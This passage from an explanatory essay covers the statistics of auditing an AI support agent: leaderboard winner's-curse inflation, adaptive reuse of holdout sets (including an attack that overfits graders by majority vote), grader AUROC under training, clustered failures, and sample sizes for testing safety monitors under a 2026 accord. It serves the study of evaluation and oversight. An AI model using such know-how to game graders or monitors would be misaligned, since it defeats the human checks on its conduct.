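The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, but halving it takes four times as many tickets. It is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same tickets. If their results have correlation r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 3.5 points to about 2.5.

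If the versions really differ, choosing the one with the best score helps, but by less than its lead in score. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and the sampling error is still 2 points. The top-scoring version of 16 will then score about 4 points above the average, but only a fifth of that lead, 0.8 points, will be real.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the top score was inflated on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks with scores for 173 models. They repeatedly drew about 270 tasks at random, ranked the models on them, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded the same model's score on all 500. After adjusting for sample size, they concluded that the top score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.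 In a simulation with known true scores, their correction reduced the average inflation of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21.

Readers cannot correct for versions that were tested but never reported. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

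Repeated selection on a small set can inflate scores much further. Hu and Tang had models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of items. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unused items by 13 to 20 points when the fixed set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

A fresh sample removes the inflation because the winner's luck does not carry over to new tickets, but the new estimate still has sampling error. When Hu and Tang compared the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items, the average bias disappeared, but individual estimates of the gain were off by about 6 points.

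Reusing old tickets can make an audit of a later update more cautious. Suppose the version that scored 83.5% becomes the baseline, and an update has no real effect on accuracy but lacks the chance gains that raised the baseline's score on those tickets. The update will seem 3.5 points worse on them, so the auditor is unlikely to approve it by mistake. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses this bias to certify updates with old scores, which allows up to twice as many paired comparisons for the same budget. But a real improvement of 2 points may look like a decline.

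### Questions that depend on earlier answers

An auditor who searches a sample for problems faces the same bias. Suppose that 10% of tickets contain a breach in each of 50 categories, and people check 20 tickets per category. The worst category in the sample will have a sample breach rate of about 27% on average, although its true rate is 10%, like the others.

If the auditor lists all the questions beforehand, the remedy is cheap. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error on each question, and the auditor can add up those chances. To answer k questions about rates, all to within an additive error a, it is enough to have

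n ≥ ln(2k/δ)/(2a²)

checked records. With a at 5 percentage points and δ at 5%, one question takes 738 records, 1,000 questions take 2,120, and a million take 3,501. The shared audit sets described earlier benefit from this slow growth because their criteria are fixed in advance. They lose the guarantee if the developer changes the model in response to the results and then uses the same set again.

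*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on repeated scoring. In a version with tickets, an auditor hides people's verdicts on 4,000 tickets from the developer but reports how often any AI grader the developer proposes matches those verdicts. The developer submits 1,000 graders that guess at random. With 95% confidence, all their scores are within 3.6 percentage points of the true value, 50%.

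The developer keeps the roughly 500 graders that scored above 50% and builds a new one that takes their majority vote. Each of the 500 agrees with the secret verdicts too often, by about 0.6 points on average, and the vote combines these small advantages. The new grader agrees with about 61% of the secret verdicts but only 50% of verdicts on new tickets. The answer to this last question is wrong by 11 points, although it was the only one of the 1,001 questions that depended on earlier answers.

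*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the systematic study of this problem and showed that the auditor can answer far more questions by adding random noise to the answers. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) improved the bounds. The table gives the number of records needed, leaving out constants and, in the last row, logarithmic factors.

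| Method | Records needed for k questions | Multiple of 1/a² for k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, plain averages | ln k/a² | 9 |
| Each question may depend on earlier answers, plain averages | k/a² | 10,000 |
| Each question may depend on earlier answers, averages with noise | √k/a² | 100 |

Collecting a fresh sample for every question also takes a number of records proportional to k. Halving the error takes four times as many records with each method in the table.

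Noise helps because it hides the influence of individual records. *Differential privacy* requires that replacing any one record barely change the probability of any answer. Someone who sees only such answers can learn about the population, but not enough about the sampled records to find a question on which the sample is unrepresentative. If the auditor in the attack on the 4,000 verdicts adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points to every score, whether a random grader appears to beat 50% depends mostly on the noise. The majority vote will then agree with only about 53% of the secret verdicts instead of 61%.

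Noise also has limits. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) proved that no computationally efficient method can give valid answers to about n³ adaptive questions from n records. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this to about n², which matches what noise achieves at a fixed accuracy. Their proof uses *fingerprinting codes*, originally a way to watermark digital content so that a company can trace a pirated copy to a customer who leaked it. The questions act like watermarks, so the answers gradually reveal which records are in the sample. The final question then concerns a property on which those records differ from the population.

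The limit rests on a standard assumption in cryptography. For records with very many attributes, it holds without that assumption, even for methods with unlimited computing power. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that a method without randomness can fail much earlier, after about n questions, if the person asking has unlimited computing power.

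An auditor can use the same sample to answer more questions by revealing less about it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a method called Thresholdout, in which the developer works with an open set of checked records and the auditor keeps a second set hidden. If the two sets' answers to a question differ by less than a noisy threshold, the developer receives only the answer from the open set. Otherwise, the developer receives a noisy answer from the hidden set, and the auditor deducts one from a fixed budget. The auditor stops answering when the budget runs out. A developer who hasn't overfitted to the open set will rarely use any of the budget.

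Blum and Hardt propose the simpler rule of publishing a new leaderboard score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. In their simulated attack on 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the error under this rule stayed within the range expected from chance. The rule protects less well when the auditor reports many criteria, because a version can then set a new record in many ways. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that once the number of criteria is on the order of ln k, the sample may again have to grow with √k.

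These bounds describe the worst case, and ordinary reuse has often been less harmful. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a data science site, that found little evidence of severe overfitting. But those competitions kept the correct answers hidden. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), where the answers were public, a small model overfitted to the test questions scored 93.8% on MMLU, compared with 80.9% for the best model on an established leaderboard. An auditor who publishes checked tickets should therefore not use them to test later versions.

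### When a better model makes its grader look worse

Training on audit results also changes which failures remain, which can mislead an auditor even if every record is new. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies this effect in audits of an AI grader that judges one requirement of a task. These audits measure the grader's quality rather than a total.

Suppose a reply succeeds only if it follows policy and also solves the customer's problem, and a grader judges only whether it follows policy. The developer tests the grader by its AUROC, which is here the chance that a random successful reply gets a higher score than a random failed one. Let q be the share of failed replies that follow policy and fail only because they don't solve the problem. The AUROC is then

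A = (1 − q)·A_own + q·A_cross,

where A_own compares successful replies with those that break policy, and A_cross compares them with those that follow policy but don't solve the problem.

A perfect policy grader has an A_own of 1. Its A_cross is ½ because all the replies in that comparison follow policy, so its overall AUROC is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failed replies that follow policy. If q is 20%, the grader scores 0.90. If training makes the agent follow policy almost always, raising q to 95%, the same grader scores 0.525, barely better than guessing.

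Cieślak and Łubiński observed this in two experiments. In one, a language model designed engines that had to be feasible to build and meet a mass target. Training raised the share of designs that met both requirements from 2.6% to 9.5%, while the AUROC of the feasibility grader fell from 0.80 to 0.51. In the other, answers to school mathematics problems had to be correct and in a required format. The success rate rose from 30% to 65%, while the AUROC of the format grader fell from 0.92 to 0.51.

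The graders could still detect the failures they were built to find. A_own was between 0.94 and 0.99 in later engine runs and 0.995 for the format grader after training. A perfect grader's overall AUROC would have fallen in much the same way, from 0.833 to 0.515 for the engines and from 0.922 to 0.519 for the mathematics problems.

When q is large, knowing it is not enough to estimate A_own from the overall AUROC. In the mathematics experiment, q was 0.96 after training, so an overall AUROC of 0.51 was compatible with any A_own from 0 to 1. The audit can even rank a worse grader above a perfect one. On one set of engine designs with q = 0.97, a learned feasibility grader scored 0.532 and a perfect one scored 0.515, because the learned grader's scores were also slightly related to mass.

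To measure A_own directly, people have to label failed outputs according to which requirement they failed. The number of labels is on the order of

ln(1/δ)/(ε²(1 − q)),

where ε is here an additive error in A_own. Only a share 1 − q of the labeled failures are of the kind the grader should catch, so the cost rises as they become rare. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 5%, the explicit bound that Cieślak and Łubiński prove gives about 2,100 labels for q = 16% and 43,800 for q = 96%. They also prove that no method based on randomly drawn failures can do better than this order of growth.

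A developer who sees the AUROC fall may retrain the grader on recent outputs, which can damage a grader that was working well. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with models that write programs to detect heartbeats in electrocardiograms. At first, the grader perfectly recognized programs that broke limits on time, computation or memory. They then retrained it on outputs labeled only by whether the program met all requirements. On outputs from the model before its training, the grader's AUROC for those limits fell by 0.09 to 0.12 for neural networks and by 0.43 to 0.48 for graders built from decision trees. When the retrained graders helped select one program out of 16, violations rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

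Labeling the outputs by the correct requirement avoided most of this damage, but the AUROC still fell by 0.235 in one of four settings. The trained model produced few violations, so the grader had little to learn from. Mixing correctly labeled outputs from before the model's training back into the data kept the AUROC at 1.000 in all four settings.

A similar method corrects the audit itself. The auditor builds two sets of failed outputs with known values of q and solves the mixture formula for A_own. If q is 20% in one set and 80% in the other, a perfect grader scores 0.90 and 0.60, so A_own is (0.8 × 0.90 − 0.2 × 0.60)/0.6, or 1. This method requires the grader to rank each kind of failure as well in one set as in the other.

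The retraining results come from one benchmark with small graders, and Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a grader based on a large language model. In an audit of a total, a damaged grader mainly increases the number of human checks needed, because a random sample of those checks still corrects the grader's errors. A developer who relies on the grader to block bad replies has no such sample to correct them.

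### Failures that come in clusters

A faulty instruction or an outage can cause the same breach in many tickets. If the auditor samples whole groups of tickets, such as all those from one customer, each additional ticket from a group adds less information than one from outside it.

Let m be the number of tickets checked in each group, σ² the variance of a single ticket, and ρ the correlation between two tickets in the same group. The variance of a group's sum contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², which add up to mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Compared with independent tickets, the variance is therefore larger by the factor

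1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the *design effect*. Suppose people check 50 tickets from each of 40 customers, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 2,000 checks are worth only about 580 independent ones. Matching the precision of 2,000 independent checks would take 6,900. Cieślak and Łubiński had to allow for such clusters because their 500 heartbeat test tasks came from only 12 people. They calculated their margins of error by resampling people instead of tasks.

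Once the list is finished, the auditor can avoid the design effect by drawing each ticket separately and at random from the whole list, because the draws are then independent even if the breaches are not.

Simple random sampling doesn't solve the problem if the question is how often the agent tends to fail. The earlier figure of about 6% for chance variation in the monthly count applies only if breaches arise independently. If the month's 1,000 breaches came from 20 independent incidents with 50 breaches each, the count would have a standard deviation of about 50 × √20, or 224, which gives a 95% margin of about 44%. Checking all 1,000,000 tickets would not reduce this uncertainty, because the month contains only 20 independent incidents.

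Clusters also weaken the guarantees for repeated questions, because most of the theory behind those guarantees assumes independent records. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) notes that much less is known about correlated data.

### From last month to next month

An audit of October's tickets supports a conclusion about October. Applying that conclusion to November requires at least that the agent's model, instructions and tools stay the same and that the tickets be of the same kind.

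Suppose that 95% of October's tickets are routine, with a breach rate of 0.05%, and 5% are disputes, with a breach rate of 1.05%. The overall rate is 0.1%. If disputes make up 15% of tickets in November, the overall rate doubles to 0.2%, even though the agent has not changed. An auditor who had estimated the two rates separately could predict the new overall rate by weighting each one by its share of November's tickets. This assumes that the rate within each type stays the same. Estimating both rates precisely also takes more checks than estimating one overall rate.

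Without that assumption, the auditor can use a limit on the total variation distance between the two months, but this is too weak for rare failures. A distance of 10 percentage points, which is how much the mix changed, would allow a breach rate of up to 10.1%.

Performance can change even when people try to reproduce the old conditions. Researchers followed the original collection process to build new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, largely because the new images differed from the old ones rather than because developers had overfitted to the old tests. Reweighting can fail for the same reason. In one of Cieślak and Łubiński's tests on new data, A_own itself dropped from 0.965 to 0.821, and a forecast that assumed it would stay the same was off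 by 0.101.

Several months of audits can show how much the breach rate usually changes from month to month. Suppose 12 monthly audits find an average rate of 0.10%, with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points between months. If the monthly rates are independent draws from one normal distribution, the next month's rate has a 95% chance of falling between about 0.054% and 0.146%. Checking more tickets each month would hardly narrow this range if the variation reflects real differences between months. A trend or a new version of the agent would invalidate the prediction, and the auditor would need a sample of the new month's tickets to measure the change.

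## Where the views part: required precision, cost and trust in the checks

Estimates for the same million tickets range from 59 human checks to 606,000. Much of that spread arises because testing whether a claim is true takes far fewer checks than estimating the true total. The rest depends on how small the error must be, what one check costs, whether the developer fixes the records before the sample is drawn, and how often the checkers are wrong.

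### What the decision needs

A customer who pays the developer for every minute saved needs the total. Someone comparing this month's breaches with last month's needs two totals. An investor may only want a yes or no on whether the announced 4,000,000 minutes are real. A regulator who would withdraw the agent if it broke policy on more than 0.5% of tickets needs an upper bound on the violation rate.

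Testing whether the agent meets the regulator's ceiling takes relatively few checks because its breach rate is well below that ceiling. If people check about 1,550 random tickets and find at most three breaches, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% would pass this test about 93% of the time. Estimating that rate to within 10% of its value takes about 277,000 checks.

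Before the audit, the decision-maker can work out which kind of answer is enough by writing down what they would do at each possible result. If they would keep using the agent whether there were 500 breaches or 3,000, estimating the total to within 10% is wasted effort.

The audits that AI developers recently agreed to don't require a total. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The companies have since agreed to hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal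 standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Neither the four requirements nor the deadlines include a margin of error or a sample size.

Testing whether a control works is more like showing that an error rate is below a ceiling than like verifying a total. Suppose the control is a monitor that should flag policy breaches. If an auditor plants 29 known breaches and the monitor flags them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of breaches like those. Showing that it catches at least 99%, with the same confidence, takes 299 planted breaches, all flagged. Neither test measures how many breaches the agent commits, so an auditor could fulfill the accord without checking any published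 figure.

Two auditors could also fulfill it with very different amounts of work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. The standards due in January could fill part of the gap by setting a maximum acceptable failure rate and a confidence level, which would determine the sample size.

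Article 15 of the European Union's binding AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions for use. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods. Neither article gives a margin of error for the declared accuracy or a number of records to check. By contrast, the EU sets a tolerable error of 2% and a formula for the sample size for its own regional spending.

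### How small an error auditors accept

Financial auditors have long had to justify examining only part of the data. Under an earlier version of the PCAOB sampling standard, they weigh the cost and time of examining all of it against the harm a wrong decision could do. If that comparison doesn't justify accepting some uncertainty, they have to examine everything.

US auditors use a separate rule on *materiality*, AS 2105 in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, to decide how large an error has to be to matter. An error is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor, and the rule sets no general percentage. For each account, auditors then choose a lower figure, the *tolerable misstatement*. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, explains that the lower figure allows for errors auditors find but don't correct and errors they never find, so that together these can't add up to a material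 error.

The same allowance greatly increases the number of checks needed for the ticket audit. Suppose an error of 10% in the number of breaches would change the decision, but up to 5% could come from missing tickets or mistaken checkers. That leaves only 5% for sampling error, so uniform sampling takes 606,000 checks instead of 277,000.

The percentages that financial auditors use do not carry over to rare harms. The tolerable $50,000 in the PCAOB standard's example is 5% of the $1 million account, not 5% of the errors in it. The standard transfers directly to minutes saved, where a 5% tolerance means 200,000 minutes. But even the EU's 2%, applied to all tickets, would tolerate 20,000 breaches, twenty times the number the developer reported. Accounting practice is therefore a good argument for a small sample when auditing minutes, but a poor one when auditing breaches.

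### Medicare's price for imprecision

Audits of Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people over 65, don't use a fixed ε. Contractors review a sample of the claims that a doctor or supplier has billed and estimate how much Medicare overpaid in total. *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023), part of the manual from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, tells them in most cases to demand repayment of the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval instead of the full estimate. That amount is very likely below the true overpayment, so the contractor can recover money without a precise estimate.

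With the usual normal approximation, the rule is

demand ≈ estimate × (1 − 1.28 × CV/√n),

where n is the number of claims reviewed and CV is the coefficient of variation of the overpayments, with correct claims counted as zero. Suppose a clinic billed 100,000 claims of $20 each and half were improper, so that Medicare overpaid $1,000,000 and the CV is 1. After 100 reviews, the demand averages about $872,000. After 400 it is $936,000, and after 1,600 it is $968,000.

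Each further halving of the shortfall takes four times as many reviews, exactly as the pessimistic view predicts, but the growth now has a natural stopping point. If a review costs $10, going from 400 to 1,600 costs $12,000 and recovers $32,000 more. Going from 1,600 to 6,400 costs $48,000 and recovers only $16,000 more. For an overpayment T and a cost of h per review, the best number of reviews is

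n = (1.28 × CV × T/(2h))^(2/3).

This gives about 1,600 reviews and a shortfall of 3.2%. If only $100,000 were at stake, the best number would be about 345, with a shortfall of 6.9%. The stakes and the price of a check determine the acceptable error, so nobody has to choose it beforehand.

The manual doesn't prescribe this calculation, but it is consistent with it. CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) calls a universal minimum sample size "neither possible nor desirable" and tells contractors to consider their resources. It also rejects complaints that a sample was too small if they ignore how the contractor drew it. The provider has less reason to complain about imprecision, since a less precise estimate usually means a smaller repayment demand.

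A customer could pay for an AI agent in the same way. At 10 cents per minute saved, 4,000,000 minutes are worth $400,000. If the customer paid only for the lower limit, and the true minutes had a CV of 1, the developer would do best to fund about 870 checks and accept a shortfall of about 4.3%. Because the developer would bear the cost of imprecision, it would have a reason to pay to reduce it.

The rule does not hold for rare breaches. Medicare contractors may extrapolate only after finding a sustained or high level of payment error, or after an attempt to educate the provider has failed. The 2019 text gave an error rate of at least 50% in an earlier review as an example of a high level, while the 2023 revision refers to rates that are high compared with those of similar providers. Estimating a rate of 0.1% with the same relative error takes about a thousand times as many checks as estimating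 a rate of 50%.

The normal approximation also understates how many rare harms there could be. For harms, the cautious figure is the upper limit, and if a sample of 1,000 tickets contains no breach, the approximation puts that limit at zero. An exact calculation at the same 90% confidence puts the limit at about 2,300 breaches on the list. CMS acknowledges that standard methods may not reach 90% coverage in every case but considers them generally appropriate. That position is easier to defend for common overpayments than for rare breaches.

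The rule has critics even in its own field. ICD10monitor's *The Evolution of the Medicare Program Integrity Manual* reports that some repayment demands are large enough to bankrupt a provider, and that statisticians who examine the auditors' work are almost always appalled by it. Providers' lawyers bring in these statisticians, so their verdict is not neutral.

When the true overpayment is high and the sampled claims are larger than average, the estimate can exceed everything Medicare paid, and the manual then requires contractors to cap the demand at the total payment. Value-proportional sampling avoids this problem because each draw estimates what share of the payment was improper, and that share can't exceed 100%.

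### What one check costs

At ten minutes a ticket and an assumed $60 an hour, a human check costs $10. Checking other kinds of record can cost far less or far more. Reading one ballot in Georgia's 2024 audit took an estimated 25 seconds, which would cost 42 cents at the same wage. If a clinician earning $200 an hour needed half an hour to judge a mental health conversation, the check would cost $100.

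For a budget B and a price h per check, uniform sampling gives a relative error of about

ε ≈ z × CV × √(h/B).

On a fixed budget, the error grows with the square root of the cost per check. With a CV of 1, a budget of $10,000 gives an error of 1.3% if each check costs 42 cents, 6.2% at $10 and 20% at $100.

The price of a human check matters less for choosing between methods, because it multiplies every method's count of checks by the same amount. It matters most when the alternative is an AI grader. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, few graders reduced the number of human labels needed, and at $10 a label only some of those would also save money.

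Quicker checks cost less but may be less accurate. Reading the agent's account of a refund takes a minute, while finding the refund in the payment records might take ten. A pilot could show whether the longer check is worth the extra time. Several people would independently check the same 100 tickets, some quickly and some with full records, and note their times and verdicts. If the extra nine minutes seldom changed a verdict, the auditor could use the quick check and spend the money saved on checking more tickets.

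### One budget for the ticket list

The table lists the cost of estimating the number of breaches by each method, assuming the developer's count of 1,000 is correct. Each check costs $10, and the target is an error of 10% at 95% confidence. The 10% target doesn't apply to the ceiling, which gives only an upper limit. The grader is the one described earlier, which flags 2,000 tickets and catches 900 of the breaches.

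| Method | Human checks | Cost | What the auditor learns | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform estimation | 277,000 | $2.8 million | The true number, to within 10% | Checkers who wrongly mark one clean ticket in 10,000 |
| Grader-assisted estimation | 40,000 | $400,000, plus the grader | The true number, to within 10% | A grader that misses far more than 100 breaches |
| Spot-checking the developer's evaluations | 30,000 by the auditor, 1,000,000 by the developer | $300,000 and $10 million | A yes or no on the claimed 1,000 | Disagreement on more than one ticket in 20,000 |
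| Certification | 29,200 | $292,000 | A yes or no on the claimed 1,000 | Even a few breaches that the agent failed to mark |
| Ceiling | 2,995 | $30,000 | At most about 2,600 breaches | Checkers who overlook breaches |

Certification and spot-checking cost the auditor about the same because in both the auditor looks for a few false entries among a million. Under certification, the entries are the agent's own marks. Under spot-checking, the developer's staff evaluate every ticket again, which costs $10 million and is worth it only if the agent's marks are poor. The developer could save most of that money by using an AI grader, but the grader in the example is wrong on 1,200 tickets, about one in 830, which is far more disagreement than the method allows.

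The number of checks given for certification also holds only if the list is nearly perfect. If the agent had failed to mark 20 breaches, the claimed number would be only 2% too low, well within the tolerance. But the sample would include at least one of the 20 about 45% of the time, and the audit would then end without a certificate or a total. An auditor who expects a few such errors should plan for an estimate from the start, and grader-assisted estimation requires only about a third more checks.

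Halving the allowed error to 5% raises the number of checks to 606,000 for uniform estimation, about 135,000 for grader-assisted estimation, and 57,000 for certification. The ceiling stays at 2,995 because it doesn't depend on ε.

For minutes saved, the same disagreement involves very little money. With a CV of 1 and an error of 10%, uniform estimation takes 384 checks, or $3,840. A grader whose scores correlate at 0.7 with the truth reduces that to about $1,960, and certification takes 29 checks, or $290. Even if each check were an hour-long timed comparison at $60, the most expensive method would cost about $23,000. The argument about 1/ε² therefore matters for the cost of auditing rare harms but hardly matters for ordinary productivity figures, unless a few huge tickets dominate the total.

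### Whether the records stay fixed

Every row of the table assumes that the developer fixed the list and the transcripts before the draw. Medicare audits meet only half of this condition. The claims are fixed because the provider has already submitted them for payment, and contractors must document the random numbers so that others can repeat the draw. But when contractors give advance notice, CMS has them tell the provider which claims they will examine and allow 30 days to hand over the medical records. A dishonest provider could alter the records in that time. Similarly, a developer who published a hash of the agent's entries, but not of the transcripts, could alter the transcripts after the draw.

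Medicare is stricter about missing evidence. Its 2023 rules count a claim with no records as an overpayment. An auditor could likewise count every ticket without a transcript as a breach that saved no minutes. If 1% of the tickets lacked transcripts, the number of breaches would rise from the reported 1,000 to about 11,000. This gives the developer a strong reason to keep its logs, but the resulting number is partly a penalty and no longer an estimate of what the agent did.

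Two findings would settle the matter for a particular audit. A hash of the full transcripts, published before anyone could know the random seed, would show that nobody changed them afterward. A match with a log that the developer doesn't control would show that the list was complete. Neither protects against a scope chosen to favor the developer. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favorable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system, and that an evaluator who helped design the controls may not judge them objectively. The outside auditors hired under the accord will therefore need some say over which records they sample from and a fair way to draw the sample.

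### How often the checkers are wrong

Financial auditors separate *sampling risk*, which comes from not checking everything, from *nonsampling risk*, which comes from all other causes. More checks reduce only sampling risk. If people wrongly mark one in a thousand clean tickets as breaches, both ways of estimating the total will add about 1,000 false breaches to the 1,000 real ones, regardless of the grader.

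The same mistakes affect the other methods differently. In the certification sample, people would mark about 29 clean tickets as breaches, and the audit would reject a correct claim. In the ceiling sample, they would mark about three clean tickets as breaches in addition to the three real ones. This would raise the upper limit from 2,600 breaches to about 4,000, which is less useful but still true. Missed breaches are the greater danger for a ceiling. If checkers miss 10% of breaches, the real limit is about 2,900, and the auditor can't tell this from the sample.

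If a second person rechecks every marked ticket and makes mistakes independently of the first, most of these false alarms disappear. This adds at most about 950 checks, or $9,500, under any method in the table.

Overlooked breaches cost more to find, and those hidden by a convincing explanation require evidence from outside the agent's account. Medicare, for example, requires suppliers of medical equipment to keep proof of delivery for seven years, and CMS has contractors deny any item without it, however well the supplier has documented the patient's need. For the support agent, the decisive test would be to compare a few hundred tickets that people had passed as clean with the payment records. If this revealed breaches the checkers had missed, the auditor would have to change how people check before paying for a larger sample.
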